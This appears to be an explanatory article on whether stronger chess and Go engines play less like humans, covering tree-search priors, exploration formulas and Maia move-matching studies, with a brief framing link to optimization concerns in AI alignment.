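# Do stronger game-playing AI systems move further from human play?

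## The question and the terms it needs

A game engine is a computer program that plays a game such as chess or Go. The best engines beat every human player and sometimes choose moves that strong players would have dismissed. Some writers take these moves as evidence for the general claim that the more capable a system is, the further its choices move from options people would have considered. Nobody disputes that engines sometimes play such moves, but it is much less clear that they play more of them as they get stronger, which the general claim also requires.

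People who worry about the goals of AI systems cite games because whoever sets a goal usually expects the system to stay within some range of methods. If a stronger optimizer (a system that looks for the option with the highest score) leaves that range, a goal that did no harm with a weak system could do harm with a strong one. In the worst version of this, called edge instantiation, the best-scoring option lies at an extreme that the person who set the goal never intended. Others reply that games are a special case. The rules of chess fix every permitted action and determine who has won, so a bizarre move that wins is just a good move. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) could give their program AlphaZero the complete rules and score each finished game as −1, 0 or +1. Few tasks outside games have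 such exact rules and scoring.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine starts from its candidate moves, the legal moves in the current position. It looks ahead by trying a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, which produces a branching tree of possible games. The tree is far too big to search completely. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go, so there are roughly 35^80 and 250^150 possible sequences. The engine therefore stops early and evaluates the position it has reached, which means assigning it a number that estimates who will win. It can also save effort by examining only the moves that look promising.

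Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, belongs to the older family, alpha-beta search. This method assumes that each side will pick its best move, works backward from the evaluated positions to the present one, and skips branches that provably cannot affect the choice. Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to cut or shorten lines that look poor. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero faced in 2017, evaluated positions with handwritten features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight.

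AlphaGo, AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search guided by neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, called the prior. A value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo Zero and its successors combine the two in one network. The search runs many simulations, each of which follows a path down the tree, favouring moves with a high prior, few earlier visits and good results so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the estimate to update the running average of every move on the path. When the simulations end, the engine plays the move it visited most.

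This method is far more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but it won 28 of their 100 games and lost none. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) notes that some people later contested the conditions of that match.

The source of the prior matters for the question. AlphaGo's policy network began as an imitation model, a network that learns to predict the move a human would play. It trained on 30 million positions from the KGS Go server, an online playing site, and predicted 57.0% of the moves in games it had not trained on. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random moves and improving it through self-play. The network guides a search, which usually finds better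 moves than the network alone would pick. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward the search's choices, and its forecast of the winner toward the actual result. The improved network guides the next round of games.

During self-play, KataGo also mixes random noise into the network's prior at the start of a search, using one part noise to three parts prior, to help it discover unexpected moves. Wu (2020) describes this method, copied from AlphaZero, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. An unexpected move here is one to which the network gives a low prior, though a human player might find it ordinary.

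The table lists the systems in order. The dates of the AlphaGo versions come from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The match scores against Lee Sedol and the history before AlphaGo come from Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play*.

| Date | System | How it chooses moves | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Alpha-beta, handwritten evaluation | Beat chess champion Garry Kasparov |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Tree search; networks begun on human games | Beat European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
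| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Similar to AlphaGo Fan | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero's design plus human data | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Tree search; self-play only | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Tree search; self-play only | Same method for chess, shogi and Go |
| February 2019 | KataGo | Tree search; self-play | Open-source Go engine trained at far lower cost |
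| By 2020 | Leela Chess Zero | Open-source version of AlphaZero | Main rival to Stockfish in later engine finals |
| August 2020 | Stockfish with a neural network | Alpha-beta; network evaluates | Beginning of the end for handwritten evaluation |

The families have since become more similar. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but its developers trained version 19's evaluation network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Findings about Stockfish from 2017 or early 2020 concern an engine that used an evaluation function written by people, so they may not apply to the current version.

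### Ways of getting stronger

Strength means how often a player beats others, and is usually measured by Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), or 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for 400. The Stockfish team rated version 14 at least 400 points above Stockfish 7, a top engine in 2016.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, lists the scale's weaknesses. Ratings are relative, so one can shift a whole list up or down without changing any prediction. They also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which makes them useless for a game like rock-paper-scissors. Ratings from separate pools of players can't be compared either. Leela's internal ratings and the ratings of people on the chess site Lichess are on different scales, which makes it awkward to rank beginners and engines together and find the rating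 at which moves start to look strange.

A developer can also make a system stronger by enlarging its search budget (how many positions it examines before it moves), training it for longer, or using a bigger network. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and varied the depth and width of the network, the length of training and the amount of search at play time. Ten times more training computation made up for about fifteen times less search at the same Elo. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that Elo in Connect Four and Pentago rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters in the network.

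Search alone can make a program much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 Elo when it played its top-rated move with no look-ahead, and the full program reached 5,185 with search.

Equal Elo ratings only mean equal results. A large network with little search and a small network with a lot of search might win equally often but choose different moves, and one could play much more like a human. Which of two networks is stronger can also depend on whether they play alone or guide a search. The version of AlphaGo's policy network that had improved through self-play beat the version trained only on human games more than 80% of the time, yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when the human-trained version guided its search. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play version concentrates on the single best one.

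Training runs tend to change several things at once. In KataGo's main 19-day run, Wu began with a network of 6 blocks (a block is a group of layers) and moved up to 10, 15 and finally 20. During the first two days, he also raised the cap on a full search from 600 simulated continuations to 1,000. A plot of agreement with human players over such a run would show whether later versions of KataGo play more or less like people, but not whether longer training, the bigger network or the larger search was responsible.

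### Which humans, and how far from them

A human-typical move is one that players of a stated skill level and period often choose in that position. Both the level and the period matter. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared chess engines with Lichess players in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess is 1525, and about one player in ten is above 2000. The players in the study are mostly club-level amateurs or weaker. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with the moves of Go professionals. An engine could easily move away from amateur play while approaching professional play, because strong players also differ from weak ones. It would be misleading to call that "drift from human play" if the engine had only stopped making beginners' mistakes.

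The period of the human baseline matters because professionals study the engines. Plaat writes that Go players now take inspiration from AlphaGo's games and try to learn from its unusual moves. If a move looked foreign in 2015 but half the profession plays it today, an engine that chooses it is far from the old baseline and close to the new one, even though the engine has not changed. For Go, professional games from before 2016 give a fairly clean record of play without strong engines. Chess needs an older record, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and McIlroy-Young and colleagues date clearly superhuman chess programs to 2005 at the latest.

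In July 2024 the KataGo project released a network that predicts human moves and can be used to make the choice explicit. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes settings for players of different ranks and for professionals of different years. The release announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, gives 1800 as the earliest year.

The simplest measure of distance from human play is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the system's first choice is the move the human played. It is easy to misread, because players facing the same position often choose differently. AlphaGo's imitation network was trained only to copy human moves, and it still missed 43% of them. An engine that matches 45% of human moves is therefore much closer to human play than that figure suggests. The measure also counts every miss equally, whether the engine chose the second most popular human move or one that nobody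 has ever played.

A human model like KataGo's can separate those cases because it gives each move a probability. One can then count how often an engine plays moves to which the model gives a probability under, say, 1%. If the engine also produces probabilities, as a policy network does, one can compare the two full sets using KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Both measures depend on the model being good, and models are least reliable about rare moves, which are the ones of interest.

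Moving away from human play can also mean surprising experts, as in famous cases such as move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. An expert can notice that a move breaks a principle or serves a plan nobody had thought of, which the move's probability does not capture. But a stronger system can also seem more human. After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, many commentators remarked that AlphaZero played in a more dynamic, human style.

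An invented example shows how two of these measures can disagree. Suppose that in each of 100 positions a human model gives move A a probability of 50%, B 30%, C 19.9% and D 0.1%. A weaker engine plays A in 90 of the positions and D in the other 10, while a stronger engine plays B every time. If people choose as the model predicts, the weaker engine will match about 45% of their moves and the stronger one 30%, so by move-matching the stronger engine is much further from human play. But the weaker engine has played ten moves with a probability below 1% and the stronger engine none, so by that measure the weaker engine is further away. An expert reviewing the games would probably notice the weaker engine's ten strange moves and overlook the stronger engine's consistent preference for B, which is a reasonable move.

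Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did but lost to the self-taught player, which led them to suggest that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". The baseline is professional Go, and the measure is how often a network's first choice matches the professional's move. Because this compares a network trained on human games with one that was not, it shows that a system can be both stronger and less like people. Drift, in the sense used here, is a fall in agreement with human play as one system gets stronger, so evidence for it has to come from the same system at several strengths.

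## How search departs from human habits, in theory

The prior of a system trained on human games reflects human habits. Search can depart from those habits only if it runs enough simulations on a move that people rarely play. The number required can be calculated by hand from AlphaGo's rule for choosing which moves to examine.

### One search, step by step

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its self-play games, which took about 0.4 seconds. For every legal move a in a position s, the program stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the move's prior. The visit count n(a) is the number of simulations that have already gone through the move. Q(s,a) is the average evaluation that those simulations returned, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.10 means winning about 55% of the time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a search that repeats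 three steps and ends with a fourth:

1. **Select.** Starting from the position on the board, the program takes the move with the highest score, Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + n(a)). Here N is the total number of visits to all moves in s, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The program repeats this for the other player in the next position, and so on until it reaches a position it has not examined.
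2. **Evaluate.** The network returns a value for the new position and a prior for each legal move in it. Those moves start with n = 0 and Q = 0.
3. **Update.** The program goes back along the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it and recomputes each average, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
4. **Play.** The program plays the most visited move, except in the first 30 moves of a self-play game, when it picks at random in proportion to visits so that the games vary.

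Habit affects the score only through its second term, the exploration bonus, which grows slowly for a move while the search visits other moves. The original AlphaGo used the same rule, and KataGo uses it with c = 1.1.

### How long a rare move waits

Suppose c = 1 and, ignoring other legal moves, the usual move has a prior of 0.5 and a value of 0.10 on every visit. A rare move has a prior of 0.01, no visits, and a starting value of 0. After N visits to the usual move, its score is 0.10 + 0.5√N/(1 + N), and the rare move's score is 0.01√N. At N = 100, the usual move scores 0.150 and the rare move 0.100. The scores cross at about 0.137, so the rare move gets its first visit after about 190 simulations.

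For longer searches there is a shortcut. The usual move's bonus is roughly 0.5/√N, which becomes negligible, so the rare move's bonus only has to cover the gap between the two values. Setting c · P · √N equal to the gap gives

N ≈ (value gap / (c · P))²

A prior ten times smaller therefore needs a hundred times the budget.

| Prior of the rare move | Simulations before its first visit | Rule of thumb |
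|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 190 | 100 |
| 0.001 | about 11,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1 million | 1 million |

In a real position the other moves also take visits, so a move with a low prior gets its first visit later than in this example. With 1,600 simulations, a move in the example needs a prior of almost 0.3% to get one visit. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second for a minute per move. That is almost 5 million positions, enough in the example to reach a move with a prior of about 1 in 22,000. A search with the same network could therefore find a move in a match that it had passed over in every training game.

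The program plays the move with the most visits, so it may search a rare move and still not play it. Suppose the rare move turns out to be worth 0.30. From then on it has the higher score and gets every simulation, but the usual move already has nearly 190 visits. The program needs a total budget of about 375 simulations before it plays the rare move. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe a partial remedy in the match version of the original AlphaGo, which searched for longer when the most visited move and the highest-valued move were different.

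The first evaluation can also be wrong. If it is −0.20, the search does not visit the rare move again until about 3,800 simulations, even if the move is good. In informal tests of KataGo, Wu saw that a good move could get a poor first evaluation and then no further search.

### Starting values and noise

The value the program gives an unvisited move makes a large difference because it sets the size of the gap. AlphaGo Zero starts every move at 0, which stands for an even game. If the usual move is worth 0.60, the gap is 0.60, and the rule of thumb gives 3,600 simulations for a prior of 0.01, not 100. If the player is losing and the usual move is worth −0.30, every unvisited move looks better than the usual one, and the search soon tries them all. AlphaGo Zero's search is therefore narrower when it is ahead and wider when it is behind, regardless of how good the rare moves are.

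KataGo gives an unvisited move an initial value slightly below the position's average, subtracting 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already visited. In the example, the gap is 0.14 regardless of who is ahead, and it roughly doubles the wait for a move's first visit. During training searches that use noise, KataGo does not subtract anything for moves from the position on the board. The gap is then close to zero, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 5,000 simulations.

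The noise can get an unlikely move searched even sooner. In both AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, it supplies a quarter of the prior and usually puts most of its weight on a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 receives a fifth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.05, and in the example the search visits it after about 15 simulations. In KataGo, Wu's rule then gives each visited move at least √(2 · P · N) simulations, or about three for a prior of 0.01 in a search of 600. Most such moves are bad, so Wu removes the extra visits from the training data unless the search found the move to be good.

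The programs add noise only to the choice of the next move, which limits its effect on long plans. A plan that needs an unusual move three turns later still depends on the unmodified prior there. At that later position, the N in the formula also counts only the visits to that position, which are far fewer than the visits in the whole search.

### The prior as a shrinking penalty

First visits explain when a search can notice a move. How the visits end up divided has a neat description, which Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out. They showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution to a trade-off. The solution is the set of shares that maximizes average value minus λ times the KL divergence between the prior and the shares, where

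λ = c · √N / (number of legal moves + N)

The search is thus penalized for departing from the prior, and the penalty weakens as it runs longer. For large N, the penalty's weight λ is close to c/√N, so four times as many simulations halve it. In the solution, each move's share is λ · P / (α − Q), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes these as the shares at which every move has the same selection score. Each visit goes to the move with the highest score and lowers that move's bonus, which keeps pulling the scores together.

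The table applies the formula to a position with two legal moves, where c = 1 and the rare move has a prior of 1%. It shows how the rare move's share of visits changes with the budget. The calculation assumes that the search already has the right value for both moves, so it leaves out the time before the rare move's first visit.

| Simulations | Rare move better by 0.10 | Moves equal | Usual move better by 0.10 |
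|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 11% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 51% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1,600 | 75% | 1% | 0.2% |

Longer search moves away from the prior only in the first column. In the last column, search gives the prior's favourite move more weight than the prior does. When the moves are equally good, search returns the prior unchanged at any budget. Wu also notes this property of the selection rule and thinks it matters for training, because other rules he tried could disrupt training even when they made the program win more matches.

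Silver, Huang and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo tree search converges to optimal play as simulations increase. With endless search, a human prior therefore stops influencing the choice of move. It can delay a move for a very long time but can't exclude it, provided that the network gives every legal move some probability. A strong program that still plays like a person needs a penalty for departing from the prior that doesn't shrink as the search continues, and some researchers have built searches with such a penalty.

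### How training adds up departures

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning a procedure that takes one way of choosing moves and returns a better one. Training then pushes the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. In AlphaGo Zero, each round produced 25,000 games. A new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

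Suppose the rare move is better by 0.10, as in the table, and the network copies the visit shares exactly after each round. A search of 100 simulations turns a prior of 1% into a share of 11%. The next search starts from 11% and reaches 34%, and the three after that reach 58%, 77% and 88%. A single search from the original prior would need about 6,400 simulations to reach 88%. Each small search stays close to its own prior, but the next one starts from the updated prior, so the program can still end up far from the human games it began with.

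The loop can also strengthen a habit. If the rare move gets no visits at all, its training target is zero, and the network learns to give it an even lower prior. The next search is less likely to reach it. Grill and colleagues describe a version of this problem, in which AlphaZero's training improves only on moves that the search has sampled at least once, and some moves are sampled only with a large search budget. The noise is added for this reason. It gives neglected moves an occasional visit, from which the loop can pick them up.

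Search does not always improve on its network. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the improvement depends on sufficiently accurate value estimates. If the value network overrates some kind of position, search will lead the program toward it, and training will copy the mistake. AlphaZero also offers no guarantee of improvement when the number of simulations is small. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason for a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero, which draws a few candidate moves at random, favouring those with a high prior, then divides its simulations among them and drops the weaker ones in stages until one is left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its counterpart for games without known rules, Gumbel MuZero, as unusual in having a proof that the result is better than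 the prior. With this method, search considers a rare move if the draw includes it, without waiting for the square root of N to grow.

The starting point of the training loop also affects how closely a system agrees with people. AlphaGo Master's prior was first learned from human games, so any later difference was a departure from human habits. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its network still picked the professional's move in about half of positions, so it had found many of the same moves independently.

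### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search has no policy network, so no move has to wait a million simulations to be examined because it was given a low probability. In its pure form, the search examines every legal move to the same depth, except where it can prove that a branch won't affect the choice. A move that no human would consider is searched the same way as the most popular one, and it becomes attractive once the search is deep enough to reach its benefits. If a sacrifice wins back the material twelve plies later (a ply is one move by one player), a ten-ply search will reject it and a twelve-ply search may play it.

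Real engines don't search all moves equally. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that Stockfish 8 searched promising moves more deeply than others. It judged which moves were promising partly by rules such as what a series of captures would win or lose. A quiet sacrifice does badly on such rules, so it gets a shallower search at first. This works somewhat like a low prior, but it comes from chess knowledge written down by programmers, not from how often people play the move.

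Human judgement entered Stockfish 8 mainly through its handwritten evaluation, which compared the final positions in a search using human ideas about what makes a position good. The engine could still find sequences that no person would calculate, and it could rate an unusual move highly if the move led to an advantage within the search. However, it would miss long-term advantages that the evaluation didn't measure. Engines of this type also often use an opening book, a list of prepared first moves that can keep them close to known openings at any strength. They often use endgame tables too, which give the optimal move when six or fewer pieces remain and have no human element.

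The two methods also handle evaluation errors differently. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of the positions it searches after a move, so individual errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta follows the best line for each side, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that it passes the largest errors up to the final choice. A strange move by an alpha-beta engine can come from a single misjudged position many moves ahead. Searching deeper will remove some of those mistakes, and the engine may return to the ordinary move.

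Later versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a trained network, which weakens this human constraint. Their alpha-beta search still has no prior learned from human moves.

### Picking the best of several human moves

A simpler way to improve on human play is to draw n moves from a model of human choices, score them all, and play the best. This is best-of-n sampling, which developers also use to improve the answers of language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each result. If a draw scores no higher than option y with probability F, and strictly lower with probability G, then best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. The original probability of y is F − G, and best-of-n multiplies it by at most n, because it can return y only if at least one of the n draws was y. With 100 draws,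 a move that people play once in 10,000 games comes up at most 1% of the time, even if it is the best move on the board. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 draws, using natural logarithms. Tree search has no such limit on the final choice, since a rare move that receives the most visits gets played every time. But it can be slower to find the move. Ten thousand draws would include the one-in-10,000 move with a probability of 63%, while the search in the worked example needed a million simulations to try it once.

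### What the theory predicts

When the usual human move is not the best one, the theory predicts that stronger systems will move away from human play. The better move has a low prior, and a stronger system plays it more often because it has enough search budget to reach it, or because training has already raised its prior. The change in any one position can be sudden, since the program plays the usual move until the better one has more visits. The system relies on its own estimates of which move is better, so a system with poor evaluations can also move away from human play toward bad moves.

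Stronger systems should match human moves more often in positions where one move is clearly best and people tend to find it. A weak engine sometimes misses an obvious recapture or a forced defence, and extra search or training corrects this. In these positions the prior and the values favour the same move, as in the last column of the visit table.

When several moves are equally good, greater strength gives no reason to choose one over another. A search guided by a human prior will tend to play the move most popular with people. A search guided by a self-play prior will play whichever move its training happened to favor, which may differ between two equally strong systems. Choosing a different move from the human player lowers move-matching accuracy, even though it makes no difference to the result.

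An engine's agreement with human moves over whole games depends on how often each kind of position occurs. For example, 100 positions might include 20 where the habitual human move is a mistake, 50 with one clearly best move and 30 with several equally good moves. If a weaker engine matches the human move in 60% of the first group, 80% of the second and 40% of the third, it makes 12 + 40 + 12 = 64 matches. A stronger engine might match 20%, 96% and 40%, for 4 + 48 + 12 = 64 matches. Overall agreement is the same, but agreement in the first group has fallen by two thirds.

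As a weak system improves, it should at first agree with people more often, while most of its progress comes from no longer missing clear moves. Once it rarely misses them, further progress has to come from positions where people go wrong, and agreement should start to fall. This turning point should come earlier when the system is compared with club players than with professionals, because club players have more mistaken habits.

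## How often chess engines of different strength play the human move

Chess is good for testing the predicted rise and fall in agreement with human moves, because people have played hundreds of millions of recorded games at known ratings and researchers can run one engine at many strengths. The best-known test is the study that introduced Maia, a family of networks that predict human moves. It found that agreement did not fall at the highest engine strengths.

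### The Maia test

McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted Lichess games from December 2019 into nine rating bins from 1100 to 1900. They kept only games in which both players belonged to the same bin, and drew 10,000 games from each. They dropped the first ten plies of every game and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per bin, and for each one they checked whether the engine chose the move the person had played.

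They dropped the opening because players know much of it by heart. Engines of the time also often played their first moves from stored opening books, which developers commonly built from databases of human games. Levene and Bar-Ilan, in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, compared a million human games with about 277,000 games between engines from 2000 to 2005. In each collection, about 44% of games began with the king's pawn moving two squares. Because of the opening books, such agreement in the first few moves is weak evidence of what an engine would choose by itself.

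McIlroy-Young and colleagues varied engine strength by limiting Stockfish to search depths between 1 and 15 plies and by taking eight Leela networks from different stages of a training run. The table gives each version's highest accuracy on any of the nine bins.

| Engine | Setting | Highest accuracy | Bin where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela | 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
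| Leela | 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela | 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela | 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

The strongest version in each engine family matched the human move most often, so stronger engines do not simply move away from human play. Leela's accuracy rose with each increase in strength. Stockfish's fell by almost four points between depths 1 and 5, then recovered and levelled off, with almost the same accuracy at depths 11, 13 and 15 despite considerable differences in playing strength. The early dip may come from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, since at depth 1 the engine's choice depends almost entirely on the human ideas in that evaluation.

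Much of Leela's rise in accuracy is the early improvement that the theory predicts, since the weakest networks still played close to randomly. The last step in the table, from 2700 to 3200, is more informative. It probably crosses into superhuman play, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a Leela rating of 3000 as superhuman, and accuracy still rose by almost six points.

An engine's match rate can also depend on the strength of the players. The players here were mostly amateurs, and the table reports each engine on the rating bin it matched best. The weaker Leela networks matched 1100-rated players best and the strongest matched 1900-rated players best, while the 2700 network matched about 40% of moves in every bin. Stockfish matched better players more often at every depth, and at depth 15 its match rate was about five percentage points higher for 1900-rated players than for 1100-rated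 ones.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also measured how much worse the second-best move was than the best, as judged by Stockfish at depth 15. As this gap grew, every engine and model matched the human move more often. They also matched it more often when the person had played a good move. These results directly support one part of the theory, that engines and people agree mostly in positions with one good move.

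### Newer engines on the same positions

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran another set of engine versions on the same test positions and divided the players into three groups by rating.

| Engine | Rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 7 | 35.7% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
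| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela 2200 | 39.8% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Leela 3700 | 40.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

The Leela labels in the two papers can't mean the same thing, because Leela 1500 matches more than 40% of human moves here, while the 1600 network in the earlier study never matched more than 31.4%. The weakest Leela that Tang and colleagues tested had probably already learned not to miss obvious moves, so their results are a better test of what happens after that stage.

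Leela's agreement with the weakest group of players changes by less than a tenth of a point from one end of its strength range to the other, with a small dip in between. Stockfish's agreement with players above 2000 rises by almost four points when its depth increases from 3 to 15, but its agreement with players up to 1600 rises by less than one point. This fits the idea that stronger engines find more of the moves that good players find and weaker players miss.

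The predicted fall in how often stronger engines match club players' moves does not appear. Overall accuracy could hide it, as in the invented example where an engine gained as many matches in clear positions as it lost in positions where people habitually err. But any such fall is small compared with the gap that already separated the weaker engine from human play. Leela 3700 and Leela 1500 differ by at most 0.6 points on any group, while Maia-2, a network trained on human games, scores 5 to 11 points higher than both.

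### Weak engines and weak players

Stockfish matched the moves of club experts more often than those of beginners at every search depth in the study. Someone who wanted to predict a 1100-rated player's moves with Stockfish would do best to use about the strongest version available, even though it plays far better than that person. Limiting a strong engine's depth therefore does not make it a better imitation of a weak player, although people often assume it does. Lichess offers computer opponents weakened this way, as eight versions of one engine with different depth limits.

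Stockfish also has a built-in option for playing at a chosen rating. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* that the engine examines several candidate moves at shallow depth and adds a random bias, which sometimes makes it choose a worse move. A random bias doesn't reproduce the causes of human mistakes, such as overlooking a long diagonal or trusting a familiar plan. Flick and colleagues treat the option's ratings only as labels. When they played three settings against each other, the settings finished in the right order but did not form a consistent Elo scale.

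Training on human games makes a network much better at predicting human moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built nine Maia networks with AlphaZero's general design, each trained on 12 million human games from one rating bin. Each network was most accurate for players at or near the rating it was trained on, with peak accuracies between about 51% and 53%. The lowest accuracy of any Maia network on any bin was 46%, about the same as the highest accuracy of any other engine.

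Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can be used to estimate how much human choices change with skill. When Tang and colleagues varied only the rating of the player to move, the network's predicted move changed in at most 22% of cases. Varying only the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. The model therefore predicts that weak and strong amateurs usually favour the same move. An engine's choices differ more from any amateur's than the choices of the weakest and strongest amateurs differ from each other.

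### Strong engines compared with each other

Strong chess engines don't always agree with each other more than with models of human play, as we would expect if they shared a single way of playing that people don't. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the first choices of every pair of models across all their test positions. The strongest Leela chose the same move as Maia 1900, the model of 1900-rated players, in 63% of positions, but the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47%. Stockfish agreed with Maia 1900 in 46%, about as often as it agreed with Leela.

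Leela also moved toward the human models as it trained. Its agreement with Maia 1100 rose from 32% for the weakest network to 39%, 48%, 54% and finally 57%. Its agreement with Stockfish at depth 15 rose too, from 23% to 47%. The three weakest Leela networks were closer to Maia 1100 than to Maia 1900, and the strongest was closer to Maia 1900.

The 63% measures agreement with Maia, which picks the move it predicts is most likely. That move is easier to match than the move of one particular person, and the same Leela network matched actual 1900-rated players only 46% of the time. Maia's network design also comes from AlphaZero and Leela, and networks of the same kind may share preferences unrelated to human play. Leela and Stockfish may agree more often today than they did in 2020, because Stockfish's evaluation is now trained on positions scored by Leela.

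Stockfish matched human moves almost as often at depth 11 as at depth 15, even though the two depths produced different moves in 31% of positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that the way Stockfish gets stronger is largely unrelated to the way people improve.

### Adding search to a model of people

Maia is a network already trained to predict human moves, so it can be used to test how search affects the match with human play. It normally chooses a move without look-ahead. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a tree search of ten simulations, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference.

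This is the clearest case in these experiments of search moving a system away from human play. However, the search used only ten simulations, far fewer than the 190 or so needed to reach a move with a prior of 1% in the previous section's worked example. It was probably choosing the second or third most popular move instead of the first. That would count as a miss whenever the person played the most popular move, but a spectator might not find any of the moves strange.

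A different search method did not cause this problem. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it and who would win. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, and averages 50 simulations per move. In online games against players rated around 2500, a grandmaster's level, it was almost exactly as strong as its opponents.

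*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allie matched the human move 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it, on about 884,000 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. So Allie could search five times as much as the Maia version without losing accuracy. The two systems differ in too many ways to say why. Allie is a much larger network, it takes the players' ratings into account, and it does most of its searching in positions where people also calculate. A later section describes searches with a lasting penalty for leaving the human prior, which can improve accuracy slightly.

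The same paper introduces Maia-3, which plays the human move in 57.1% of those positions without search, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, gets 53.7%. Most of these gains in prediction came from better network designs and from showing the network the preceding moves.

Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's design in Leela, where it added more than 100 Elo and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. They take this as a sign that playing well and being compatible with people need not be opposing goals. That is true of the architecture, but the networks were trained separately, Maia-3 on human games and Leela on games against itself. The result therefore doesn't show whether the stronger Leela plays more human moves than the old one.

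### Engine evaluations as evidence about people

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found that adding Stockfish's evaluations to a model of human play raised its accuracy on blitz games by players rated above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1%. This looks like the opposite of the original Maia result.

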